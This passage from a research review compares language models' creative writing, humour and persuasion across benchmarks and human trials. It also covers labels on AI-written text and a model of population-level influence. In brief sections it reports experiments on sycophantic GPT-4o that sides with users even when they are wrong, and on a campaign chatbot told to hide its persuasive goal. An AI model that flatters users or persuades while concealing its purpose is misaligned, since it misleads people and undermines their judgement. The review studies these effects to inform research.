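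Averaging scores across tests is a reasonable way to check whether models that are good at stories are generally also good at humour. But a model's score on one story test may be a poor predictor of its score on one joke test, and the averages don't show this. That matters more to someone who wants a model for a particular job.

The *CreativityPrism* scores also show how including a wide range of models can change a correlation. Creative writing and logical reasoning correlate at 0.62 across all 17 models, but at −0.43 among the ten smaller open models. OLMo2-13B, for example, had the best writing score of the ten and the second-worst reasoning score. The overall correlation is positive largely because the seven bigger models beat the smaller ones at both skills. But the correlation among those seven is 0.72, and with only ten smaller models, the −0.43 could be chance. The *AGC-Bench* data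 would allow a much better test.

### Telling a model to be creative

Scores on a test of creativity should rise when a model is told to be creative. Beaty and colleagues gave 18 models the same tasks twice, once telling them to be creative and once telling them to be effective. The creative instruction had an effect of 1.40, after adjusting for length. In a separate comparison, ten models did the tasks with reasoning on and off, and reasoning had an effect of 0.34.

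Each figure is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes across models. An average gain of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives 1.40, and so does a gain of 0.07 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The larger figure may therefore mean that the instruction worked more consistently, rather than that it raised scores four times as much. The two comparisons also used different models.

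Both used only five tasks, scored by software that measures how unusual and varied the ideas in an answer are. Telling a model to be creative naturally raises such a score. A check for validity passed 99.4% of the answers, but that is a low standard for a story. The result therefore supports the scoring of these five tasks more than the ranking on the 67 tests. Models' rankings on the five tasks and the 67 tests correlate at only 0.56. Ministral 8B, a small model, ranked 69th on the 67 tests and third on the five tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 14th to last.

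Another experiment gives better support for the 67-test ranking. Models rated 1,862 creative answers that people had already rated, and models with higher creativity scores agreed more with the human ratings (a correlation of 0.73). After controlling for knowledge and reasoning, the partial correlation was 0.34. The answers included essays, poems and solutions to everyday problems but apparently no jokes, so the result does not contradict the finding that good judges of humour can be poor joke writers.

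### People and models on the same tasks

Beaty and colleagues also compared models with people on the same five tasks: finding new uses for objects, scientific thinking, design problems, completing metaphors and writing short stories. After removing invalid responses, they had results for 201 people and 80 models. They used Cronbach's alpha to measure how consistent the five scores were with each other. Alpha is 0 when the scores are unrelated and 1 when they agree perfectly. It was 0.64 for models and 0.42 for people, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

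Alpha rises with the number of tasks, so it is higher than the average correlation between them. With five tasks, the models' alpha of 0.64 implies an average correlation of about 0.26, and the people's 0.42 implies about 0.13. The models' creative skills were therefore more closely correlated than people's, but far less closely than the 0.78 for the six domains suggests. Single tasks are noisier than domain averages, and a score for unusual ideas may measure something different in a metaphor than in a design. The 80 models may also differ more in overall ability than the 201 people, which would raise the models' correlations.

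Studies of people have long given conflicting results on how general creativity is. *General and Domain-Specific Contributions to Creative Ideation and Creative Performance* describes studies in which creative activities correlated across fields such as writing, music and science. It also describes one in which three kinds of artwork by the same schoolchildren had an average correlation of only 0.18. Questionnaires reviewed in *Subjective valuation as a domain-general process in creative thinking* suggest a middle position, in which creativity correlates across many fields but more strongly between similar ones.

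In people, creative achievement is also only weakly related to intelligence. *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?*, which combines many earlier studies, found a correlation of 0.16 overall and 0.06 for everyday creativity, a category that includes humour, cooking and sport. The correlations for models are much higher, but the figures are not directly comparable because achievement in life also depends on opportunity and interest. Even human humour seems to draw on something more general, since people who are good at divergent thinking produce more creative humour than their intelligence would predict, according to *Dimensions of Musical Creativity*.

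The best person on the five tasks scored 0.65 and the best model, Kimi K2, scored 0.53. None of the tasks involved writing a joke, so the comparison cannot show whether writing and humour are more closely linked in models than in people.

### No test of persuasion

*AGC-Bench* does not include persuasion among its six domains. All its scores come from formulas and AI judges, which cannot measure whether a text changed a reader's mind. The general creativity factor therefore cannot show whether models that write better stories and jokes are also more persuasive.

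Three of the 83 models were also tested in the Yale persuasion trial of August 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked 16th for creativity, GPT-4.1 23rd and Claude Sonnet 4 27th, yet Claude was the most persuasive of the three and GPT-4.1 the least. Three models with similar creativity scores are far too few to establish a pattern. A proper test would need persuasion trials for dozens of models from across the ranking.

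## Whether persuasion, writing and humour rise with general capability

*AGC-Bench* found that models with more general knowledge tend to be more creative, but its creativity score combined stories and jokes with metaphors, science and problem solving. On the three creative writing leaderboards described below, more capable models write better, although their answers to the same request tend to be less varied. Persuasion is harder to compare with general capability because few models have been evaluated in both a persuasion trial and the usual capability tests.

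### Three leaderboards for creative writing

Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, collected published scores for dozens of models and compared them with MMLU-Pro, the broad multiple-choice exam. They used three creative-writing leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | What the models write | Who judges | Correlation with MMLU-Pro |
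|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, creative writing | Whatever visitors to the site request | The visitors, who choose between two unnamed models | 0.87 |
| EQ-Bench Creative Writing | Answers to 32 prompts meant to be difficult in areas such as humour and romance | Claude Sonnet, which compares answers on nine criteria | 0.77 |
| Mazur Creative Writing | Short stories that must include certain characters, objects and motives | Several AI models, which answer about 18 questions on each story | 0.47 |

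Human votes appear to depend more on capability than AI judges' scores do, in large part because the two figures cover different models. The Arena figure covers 40 models with MMLU-Pro scores from 22% to 89%, while the Mazur figure covers only 17, with scores from 62% to 87%. Among those 17, the Arena ratings correlate with MMLU-Pro at only about 0.62, and chance could explain the rest of the gap.

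The correlation is still about 0.75 among the 14 models in the collection that have Arena ratings and score above 80% on MMLU-Pro, so it is not only due to weak models writing badly. But most of the highest scorers are also the newest, so better post-training could explain part of the correlation.

GPT-5's ranking depends heavily on the leaderboard. It has the highest Mazur score in the collection, 8.60 out of 10, but ranks 15th of 54 on Arena. The Mazur judges check whether a story uses every required element, which rewards careful instruction following. Arena's visitors may care more about the prose. They rate GPT-4o above GPT-5, 1,423 to 1,376, although GPT-5 scores higher on MMLU-Pro, 87% to 75%. OpenAI released several versions of GPT-4o, and its Arena and MMLU-Pro scores may come from different versions.

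AI judges are also an imperfect substitute for readers. *LitBench*, by Fein, Russo and colleagues, tested judges on 2,480 pairs of Reddit stories. The best ready-made judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with people's preferences 73% of the time, and judges trained for the task reached 78%. Having a judge read more stories would average out its random errors, but not a consistent bias towards a certain style. When Tutone and colleagues compared an AI judge's ratings of human-written stories with readers' ratings, the rank correlation was 0.31 for how detailed a story was, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

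Still, general capability doesn't fully explain the agreement between Arena's voters and Mazur's AI judges. Their scores correlate at about 0.74 across the 17 models. The partial correlation, controlling for MMLU-Pro, is about 0.65, which would be unlikely by chance. Some models therefore seem to write better than their MMLU-Pro scores predict, according to both people and AI judges. Both groups could be rewarding good storytelling, or just a polished style they like.

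### Can capability be subtracted from creativity?

Schapiro and colleagues asked whether short word tests predict how creative a model is at real tasks. In the Divergent Association Task, a model lists ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible, and software scores how far apart their meanings are. In the Remote Associates Test, the model finds one word that goes with three others, such as "ice" for "cream", "skate" and "water".

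Both tests predict creative writing, but a test could do so just by measuring general capability. The study therefore used MMLU-Pro to predict each model's writing score, subtracted the prediction, and correlated the remainder with scores on the word test.

| Leaderboard | Different nouns: before and after subtracting | Linking word: before and after subtracting |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.49, 0.39 | 0.62, 0.15 |
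| EQ-Bench | 0.76, 0.53 | 0.44, 0.08 |
| Mazur | 0.61, 0.68 | 0.51, 0.28 |

The linking-word test adds little to what MMLU-Pro already predicts about writing. The test of different nouns does improve the prediction on all three leaderboards, so good writing seems to involve something that MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, does not measure. That could be a talent for distant associations or a more ordinary ability, such as following a long instruction.

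A test that predicts the Arena ratings very closely cannot keep a high figure after the subtraction. If R is a leaderboard's correlation with MMLU-Pro, a test that matched the leaderboard perfectly would correlate with the remainder at only

√(1 − R²)

For Arena, this is √(1 − 0.87²), or about 0.49. MMLU-Pro accounts for 76% of the variance in the ratings, and everything else, including noise, accounts for the other 24%. For Mazur, a perfect match would give 0.88.

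Wang and colleagues doubt that anyone can cleanly separate creativity from capability. They compared Arena's creative-writing ranking of about 18 open models with the site's other rankings:

| Arena ranking | Rank correlation with creative writing |
|---|---|
| Overall | 0.94 |
| Instruction following | 0.89 |
| Mathematics | 0.67 |
| Coding | 0.63 |

On one view, creativity requires quality as well as novelty, and quality depends partly on language skill, reasoning and the ability to follow instructions. Suppose two models write equally unusual stories, each scoring 0.5 for novelty, but the more capable model scores 0.8 for quality and the other scores 0.4. Multiplying novelty by quality gives creativity scores of 0.4 and 0.2. If capability caused the whole difference in quality, removing its effect would make the two models look equally creative, although one writes much better stories.

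This is a good argument against treating the remainder as pure creativity, but the subtraction can still help show whether writing and humour have anything in common besides general capability. The 0.94 figure exaggerates the link between creative writing and the overall ranking, because creative-writing votes count towards that ranking. All the votes also come from visitors to the same site, who may reward the same pleasant style in a poem and a piece of advice. The lower figures for mathematics and coding are therefore more informative, and they allow for models that are much better at creative writing than at those subjects, or much worse.

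### More capable models give less varied answers

Schapiro and colleagues also compared MMLU-Pro with two tests of output diversity. In Hivemind, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), a model answers the same open-ended question many times, and software measures how similar the answers are in meaning. NoveltyBench, by Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), gives credit for good answers, but less for those that essentially repeat an earlier one. Its prompts include requests to tell a riddle and to name the best car to buy.

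More capable models tend to produce less diverse output. The correlation between capability and diversity is −0.59 on Hivemind and −0.32 on NoveltyBench, though the NoveltyBench figure covers about 30 models and could be due to chance. Neither test includes GPT-5 or the other leading models of late 2025 and 2026.

On NoveltyBench, the scores of Google's Gemma 2 models fall with size, from 4.63 at 2 billion parameters to 3.93 at 9 billion and 3.77 at 27 billion. But the scores of Meta's Llama models rise from 2.81 at 1 billion parameters to 3.76 at 8 billion, then fall to 3.39 at 405 billion. NoveltyBench measures quality as well as variety, so a very small model can lose more from poor answers than it gains from varied ones.

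The test of different nouns shows that a model can do well on each answer and still repeat itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the highest average score of the 55 models. Two of its lists began "quasar, moss, anvil, melody, verdict" and "quasar, thimble, maggot, justice, tornado". Both lists are excellent, but "quasar" appeared in 39 of the model's 40 lists, and only 98 of the 400 words in those lists were different. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ranked fifth, put "justice" in all 40 of its lists. Command R+, an older model from Cohere, ranked 14th and used 351 different words.

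Raising a setting called temperature makes a model's choice of words more random. At double the usual temperature, GPT-5.4 put "quasar" in all 40 lists. More randomness can also damage the writing. When Wang and colleagues doubled the temperature of four small open models, novelty rose by 36% and quality fell by 56%. Most of the other methods they tried for making models more creative also increased novelty but reduced quality.

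Leaderboards that judge each answer separately do not penalise repetition across answers. *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* criticises existing benchmarks for this and suggests it is one reason developers have not prioritised variety. A model that gave every heroine the same name and every story the same ending could still win most of its comparisons, because no voter reads all the stories. Repetition matters more to someone who wants 20 ideas for a novel or a comedian who needs a new joke every night.

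### How post-training reduces variety

A base model is a language model before post-training, and it continues a text instead of answering requests. Schapiro and colleagues gave the test of different nouns to five base models and the post-trained version of each.

| Model | Score, base and post-trained | Different words out of 400, base and post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0, 84.0 | 341, 13 |
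| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0, 87.6 | 331, 236 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4, 76.1 | 298, 120 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.2, 81.2 | 351, 15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 65.5, 77.9 | 159, 99 |
| Average | 77.4, 81.4 | 296, 97 |

Every model used fewer different words after post-training, and the average number fell by two-thirds. The average score rose, but with only five models, the rise could be chance. The post-trained Llama 3.2 3B gave almost the same list each time, with "basket" in all 40 lists.

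The mathematics of preference training suggests a reason. Developers often reward a model for answers that people like, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The ideal result of that training is

new chance of an answer ∝ old chance × e^(reward/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model is equally likely to start a story in five ways, and people slightly prefer one of them, which earns 1 more point of reward than the others. If β is 0.25, the preferred opening gets a weight of e^4, or about 55, compared with 1 for each of the others. Its chance rises from 20% to 93%. The other four openings may be nearly as good, but the model almost stops using them.

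Two Llama models show that post-training can slightly improve single answers while greatly reducing variety. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B are the same size and differ mainly in post-training. Llama 3.3 has a higher Arena rating for creative writing (1,286 compared with 1,257), which means that visitors would prefer its writing about 54% of the time. But its diversity score is lower on both Hivemind (0.13 compared with 0.18) and NoveltyBench (2.87 compared with 3.72).

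Qwen3-235B is an exception to the usual decline in variety as models become more capable. It scores 83% on MMLU-Pro, yet its NoveltyBench score of 3.89 is higher than those of most of the much weaker models. Capable models can therefore produce varied output, and the usual decline probably results more from what developers reward than from an unavoidable effect of making models better.

### Writing and humour judgement at three sizes

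Comparing models from one family avoids some of the differences between developers. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) tested three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 on several creative tasks, including EQ-Bench and the New Yorker caption contest:

| Model | Creative writing (EQ-Bench) | Captions matched to the right cartoon | Quality of joke explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.4 | 41% | 2.09 |
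| Qwen3-4B | 39.3 | 54% | 2.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.2 | 57% | 2.78 |

Writing and humour judgement both improve with model size. However, the results cover only three small models, so they provide little evidence about whether the largest models would continue to improve. The caption tasks also do not test how well models produce humour.

In the same study, training each model on word-association games raised the writing score by less than 1 point and caption matching by between 0.3 and 2.6 percentage points. Going from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters added 17 points to the writing score and 17 percentage points to caption matching. But word games are a very indirect way to teach comedy, and the small models that other researchers trained on actual jokes and captions improved much more.

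### Persuasion beside writing and humour

No trial covered in these sections has measured both how well models persuade people and how well the same models write stories or jokes. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026) instead tested whether models can adjust how funny or persuasive a text is when told to aim for a particular level. They usually controlled one quality well but did worse when they had to control a second at the same time. The same thing happened with clarity and politeness, so the problem is not specific to humour and persuasion. Difficulty controlling both qualities at once also does not mean that funnier models are less persuasive.

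For now, the only way to compare the abilities is to combine separate studies. The next table shows the persuasive effects from the two Yale trials alongside the scores that Schapiro and colleagues collected. A dash means their collection has no score for that model. The persuasion figures are rounded, and those for August are averages of the two prompts.

| Trial | Model | Persuasive effect (points) | MMLU-Pro | Arena writing | EQ-Bench writing |
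|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19 | 87% | 1,450 | 1,777 |
| November | GPT-5 | 16 | 87% | 1,376 | 1,301 |
| November | Gemini 3 | 15 | – | – | – |
| November | Grok 4 | 12 | – | – | – |
| August | Claude Sonnet 4 | 19 | 84% | 1,384 | 1,516 |
| August | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 | – | 1,399 | 1,255 |
| August | GPT-4.1 | 15 | 82% | 1,402 | 1,419 |

Chatbots argued with different groups of people in the two trials, so persuasive effects are comparable only within a trial. In November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had the same MMLU-Pro score, but Claude did better at persuasion and on both writing leaderboards. This would fit a link between writing and persuasion that does not depend on general knowledge. However, chance could explain Claude's lead in persuasion, and the EQ-Bench judge is a Claude model.

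The August models point the other way on Arena, where their order for writing is the exact reverse of their order for persuasion. But GPT-4.1 leads Claude Sonnet 4 in writing by only 18 points, which means that visitors would choose it 53% of the time. On EQ-Bench, Claude comes first again. The evidence on humour is no clearer. Human raters in the study of the Japanese comedy game oogiri found GPT-4.1's jokes slightly funnier than Claude Sonnet 4's, although Claude was the more persuasive of the two.

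Even complete scores for the four November models would be weak evidence. Four models can finish in 24 different orders (4 × 3 × 2 × 1), so two unrelated rankings have a 1 in 24 chance of matching perfectly. With two unrelated writing leaderboards to choose from, the chance of a perfect match on at least one is about 8%. With three models, as in August, a perfect match and a perfect reversal each have a 1 in 6 chance of happening by luck.

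Researchers would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. The November trial used roughly 1,500 people per model, so a similar trial with 29 models would need more than 40,000 participants. That would be expensive but possible, since Hackenburg and colleagues' conversation study had almost 77,000, counting people once for each experiment they joined. It would be cheaper to have people compare stories and jokes by the 24 models in Hackenburg and colleagues' message study, because those models' persuasive effects are already known. Most of them are old and small by current standards, but they cover a wide range of sizes.

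### A common floor or common training?

If the three skills do improve together, one possible reason is that they all depend on writing coherently and following instructions. A model that writes gibberish, ignores the request or drifts off the subject will fail at an argument, a story and a joke. Fixing these problems will raise all three scores, even if the model learns nothing specific to any of the skills. This source of shared improvement ends once the model reliably produces usable text.

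A floor of basic competence explains the persuasion results quite well. In Hackenburg and colleagues' message study, coherence and staying on topic seemed to explain most of the larger models' advantage. The Yale trials used stronger models and found no clear further rise in persuasion with capability. Arena's correlation of 0.89 between creative writing and instruction following also fits, although it may be higher because the same people voted in both categories.

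Creative writing keeps improving among models that score above 80% on MMLU-Pro. The floor does not explain this, because these models can all write a coherent story. A more plausible explanation is that all three skills depend on post-training. If a developer rewards its model for answers that users enjoy, the model may become better at prose, at jokes and at holding someone's attention in an argument. Two models with equal knowledge could then differ in all three skills because their developers trained them differently.

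There is good evidence that post-training affects each of the three skills. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3 points in persuasive effect, fine-tuning made GPT-4o's fiction far more popular with experts, and small models trained on jokes beat much larger ones. None of these experiments tested the other two skills. Narrow training might even improve one skill while weakening another. For example, training a model on novels may make it worse at political argument, and training it to fill its replies with facts may make its stories duller.

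The two explanations also overlap, because post-training teaches a base model to follow instructions. Researchers could separate them by training one copy of a base model only to follow instructions and other copies on persuasion, fiction or comedy. If the floor matters most, the first copy should make most of the gains on all three tests. If the skills share something more specific, the copy trained on fiction should also become funnier and more persuasive than the first. Until someone runs that experiment, the floor looks like the better explanation for growth among weak models, and post-training for differences among strong ones.

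### Does persuasion require a model of the other person's mind?

Whether persuasion and humour should improve together also depends on whether persuasion requires theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and want. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, using o3, the reasoning model that did very well at explaining New Yorker cartoons.

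In the game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them. The target will switch to the persuader's proposal if it learns two particular facts, but will prefer a different proposal if it learns everything. The persuader must therefore choose what to reveal based on what the target already knows and values.

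In half of the setups, the persuader can see the target's knowledge and values. In the other half they are hidden, so the persuader has to ask. The first experiment used a computer program as the target. It answered questions truthfully, never volunteered anything, and changed its choice only when the facts justified it. In the second, people played the target with values that the researchers had assigned. In the third, people used their own values. These are the shares of games in which the persuader succeeded:

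| Target | o3, hidden | People, hidden | o3, visible | People, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| Person with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 did no better than chance when it had to find out what the target knew and valued. Human persuaders asked more questions and revealed fewer facts, an average of 2.5 per game compared with 5.3 for o3. Yet o3 persuaded real people at least as often as human persuaders did, and clearly more often when the target's knowledge and values were visible.

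o3 persuaded people without finding the right facts, as it asked those with assigned values an average of only 0.4 questions per game in the hidden condition. Moore and colleagues calculated that the program would have accepted o3's proposal in 2% of those games if it had received the same information, whereas people accepted it in 51%. People's choices were never worse for them than the program's would have been, and were better in 19% of games across both kinds of persuader. People volunteered information, and may have gone along with the persuader when two proposals looked equally good.

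The later experiments are less reliable than the first. The researchers excluded almost half of the games because the target's first choice did not match their assigned or stated values, and the 94% comes from only 18 games. The failure against the program is clearer, but it may be due to poor planning or trouble with an unhelpful partner rather than a poor understanding of minds. The model tested was also from April 2025, and newer ones may plan better.

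Still, the experiments suggest that a model can persuade people by giving a cooperative listener many plausible facts, without first working out what they think. This fits the trials in which models persuaded more when they made more factual claims. A storyteller or comedian cannot rely on this method. Adding facts usually spoils a joke, and the oogiri players' best answers depended on knowing what their audience would recognise. A model could therefore become more persuasive by recalling more relevant evidence without becoming funnier.

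## What these abilities add to AI's influence on people

Skill at writing and humour could increase a model's influence by making its arguments more convincing, or by getting more people to choose to read them and keep reading. Decades of research on stories and jokes by people suggest that they make a message slightly more convincing. Their effect on who chooses to read the message may matter more, but researchers have hardly measured that effect.

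### Stories and jokes by people

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) pools the results of many experiments on films, television series and radio dramas. In 63 comparisons with people who saw nothing or something unrelated, audiences moved towards the story's message by an average of 0.24 standard deviations. The effect was 0.28 on attitudes and 0.21 on behaviour. The effect on attitudes would be 7 points in a typical chatbot trial, where a standard deviation is about 25 points on the 0-to-100 scale. A written message from GPT-4.5 had about the same effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' conversation study, though on very different issues.

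Stories that people wrote purely to entertain persuaded audiences about as much as stories commissioned to educate them (0.24 and 0.23). The two kinds mostly covered different topics, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that fiction can persuade even when it isn't designed to.

It is much less clear that a story persuades better than a plain message with the same information. In 14 direct comparisons, stories had an average advantage of 0.23 standard deviations, but the 95% interval ran from −0.13 to 0.60, so they could be much more persuasive or slightly less.

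Rahmani and colleagues also left out written stories, the kind language models mostly produce. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a meta-analysis of 25 studies, found a correlation of only 0.063 between narratives and persuasion. The effect was significant for audio and video stories but not for printed ones. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, found larger correlations, 0.17 for beliefs and 0.19 for attitudes. With two groups of equal size, correlations of 0.063 and 0.19 correspond to differences of about 0.13 and 0.39 standard deviations between the groups' averages.

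The results also depend on what researchers measure. According to *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, statistics have more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories have more influence on what people intend to do. The political trials measured attitudes, which may partly explain why facts worked so well in them and the storytelling prompt added nothing. Stories might do better in a trial that asked whether people planned to donate or get vaccinated.

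In theory, stories persuade because an absorbed audience argues back less. Absorption could backfire if people follow the plot but miss the message, although Rahmani and colleagues found no sign of this in the average results. A story can also teach something its author never intended. Some of the experiments Rahmani and colleagues reviewed tested whether drinking shown on television makes viewers drink more, or whether conspiracy thrillers make people believe in conspiracies.

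The average effect of humour is also small. Walter, Cody and colleagues (2018), in *A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar*, pooled 89 studies and found a correlation of 0.13 between humour and persuasion, equivalent to a difference of about 0.26 standard deviations between two groups of equal size. The correlation was stronger for knowledge (0.23) than for attitudes (0.12) or intentions (0.09). Humour's effect on persuasion rose and then fell as the humour became more intense, so a model trained to be as funny as possible could become less persuasive.

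One reason may be that people don't take a joke seriously. *How satirical news impacts affective responses, learning, and persuasion* (2022), a meta-analysis with data from 22,969 people, found that satire put audiences in a better mood than regular news but made them more likely to discount the message. They learned no more from satire than from regular news, and there was only limited evidence that it persuaded them. Television satire was more persuasive than online or printed satire, which again suggests that humour does less to make text persuasive.

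Humour's effect also depends on the subject and the audience. *Health message outcomes of humor appeals* (2026), a systematic review, found humour particularly useful for people with little motivation to think about a health message, but advised against using it for severe illnesses or with some audiences, such as parents. A University of Miami study described in Gutierrez's *Understanding the many uses of humor* (2026) also found that humour's success depends on the audience.

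### Stories and jokes by AI

Few experiments have tested AI-written stories as persuasion. Chu and Liu ran three, using persuasive stories from earlier research and new versions that ChatGPT wrote from the same descriptions. Readers argued back less against ChatGPT's stories than against the human-written ones in two experiments, and about equally in the third. They were less absorbed by ChatGPT's stories in one experiment and equally absorbed in the other two.

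In *Perfectly to a Tee*, a 2024 mental health experiment, people read a story about someone coping with difficult thoughts. Stories enhanced by a language model reduced readers' belief in their own negative thoughts more than human-written stories did. But only the AI stories were tailored to the reader's situation, so the advantage may have come from the tailoring rather than from better writing.

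*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested whether people make better decisions when a language model explains another system's predictions in narrative form. People relied on the predictions somewhat more when they came with explanations, but their decisions were no more accurate than with the predictions alone. The paper also found some early evidence that the more persuasive explanations made decisions worse.

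Nobody seems to have compared how far the same argument from an AI shifts people's attitudes with and without humour. For now, the best guess comes from research on human jokes, which suggests that humour brings a small gain in persuasion that depends heavily on the audience.

### Labels on arguments, stories and jokes

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. Such labels may do little to limit the influence of an AI's political arguments, because people mostly don't discount these arguments when they know an AI made them.

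For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support rose by 9.7 points on average. The rise was 1.0 point smaller with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that chance could easily explain, and almost the same with the AI label as with no label. Older readers reacted somewhat worse to the AI label than to the human one.

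Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested labels in conversation. Their 1,500 British participants talked with GPT-5.6 Terra, which argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Attitudes moved by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one. (Neither this trial nor Gallegos and colleagues' had a group that received no persuasion, so the shifts include any drift in opinion. The comparisons between labels are still sound.)

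Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that people learned nothing new from the label, since at least 98% in every group knew they had talked to an AI. That explains their own result well, but not the result for written messages. Only 31% of the readers who saw no label in Gallegos and colleagues' study thought an AI had written the text, so the label was new information for most people and still had no clear effect. Perhaps readers judge a factual argument by its facts, regardless of who supplies them.

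A third group in the British trial saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal. Their attitudes moved by only 6.3 points, and they also argued back more and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. The experiment cannot show which part of the disclosure mattered most, though learning that a chatbot has orders to hide its purpose would put many people on guard. A dishonest campaign could also lie about its instructions.

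Some earlier studies found a penalty for AI authorship. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people rated arguments labelled as AI-written less persuasive. But people can be swayed by an argument they rate as unpersuasive, and the two trials above measured attitudes directly.

Labels seem to matter more for stories. In Chu and Liu's experiments, readers who believed that an AI had written a story were less absorbed in it, argued against it more and ended up with beliefs further from its message. *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (University of Michigan, 2026) reports that people also enjoy creative writing less when they think an AI helped with it. If this pattern holds, good fiction adds least to an AI's influence when the AI is open about being an AI, and anyone who wants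 to persuade through AI fiction has a reason to hide that an AI wrote it.

Jokes appear to suffer less from being attributed to an AI. In *A funny companion*, Rao, Wu and Cai (2025) showed the same puns to 57 Mandarin speakers, some of whom believed an AI was sending them while others believed a person was. Both groups found the puns about equally funny, though with so few people the study could have missed a moderate difference. In brain recordings, the group who believed the sender was an AI had a weaker response linked to noticing that a word doesn't fit, and a stronger later response linked to emotional evaluation. The researchers think people expected little of the AI and then revised their opinion, which is plausible but hard to confirm from brain signals.

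Rao and colleagues also describe a 2021 experiment by Bower and Steyvers, in which people gave the lowest ratings to jokes they guessed were by an AI. When the researchers named the source, the difference disappeared. People had apparently assumed that the bad jokes were the AI's.

Being an AI can even be good material for jokes. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Human, Funnier*, built a stand-up comedy chatbot that joked about being a machine, and an audience of 32 found it funnier than a standard GPT chatbot. But the researchers designed it after interviewing comedians and studying their performances, so better comic technique may explain some of the difference.

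### Warnings about flattery

An assistant can influence people without arguing for anything, for example through sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that took their side. Earlier experiments had found that such conversations make people less willing to repair a relationship.

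Some participants saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning lowered their trust in the chatbot by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, but had no clear effect on how right they felt or whether they intended to apologise or make amends. A small benefit is still possible, because the data are compatible with a drop of up to 0.2 standard deviations in how right they felt, which is larger than the 0.15 the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

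In the political trial, by contrast, learning the chatbot's purpose halved its effect on participants. That disclosure was far more specific than a general warning. People may also find it easier to resist attempts to change their minds than to resist being told they were right.

### From an experiment to a whole population

In an experiment, everyone in the persuasion group gets the message. Outside it, an AI has to reach people, they have to choose to engage, and they have to stay long enough to be persuaded. The effect then fades. As a rough formula,

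average effect on a population = share reached × share who engage × share who stay × immediate effect × share of the effect that lasts

This invented example compares two AI systems in a country with 10 million voters. One is a campaign's chatbot that argues hard for a policy, and the other is a popular general assistant whose answers lean slightly towards the same policy.

| | Campaign chatbot | General assistant |
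|---|---|---|
| Voters reached | 2 million (20%) | 5 million (50%) |
| Share of these who discuss the policy | 2% | 20% |
| Share of these who stay long enough | 50% | 50% |
| People affected | 20,000 | 500,000 |
| Immediate effect | 10 points | 1 point |
| Share left after a month | 40% | 40% |
| Average effect on all voters | 0.008 points | 0.02 points |

The assistant sways each person a tenth as much as the campaign does, but its total effect is two and a half times as large. Both effects are tiny when averaged over all voters, although the campaign moves its 20,000 listeners by an average of 4 points.

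The example also suggests that writing and humour could matter most by drawing more people to the chatbot. If better storytelling raises the immediate effect of the campaign's chatbot by a fifth, from 10 points to 12, the average effect rises from 0.008 to 0.0096. If the chatbot is instead so entertaining that 4% of people talk to it rather than 2%, the average effect doubles to 0.016.

Rahmani and colleagues suspect that the main advantage of stories is that they attract an audience. In several of their experiments, people enjoyed the story more than a plain message with the same content. But none of the experiments compared the two while letting people choose whether to watch, so the idea remains untested.

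Opposing messages reduce the total further. If a rival campaign reaches half as many people with an equally effective chatbot, the net effect falls to 0.004 points. If it reaches the same number, the average effect is zero, even though thousands of people have changed their minds in one direction or the other.

### How much survives outside the experiment

Hackenburg and colleagues call people's willingness to engage a "critical bottleneck", because the long, fact-filled conversations that worked best in their trials take a lot of effort. Nobody yet has good figures for how many people would hold such a conversation unpaid. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required participants to complete at least two rounds of chat, so their trial could not measure how many would have ignored the campaign.

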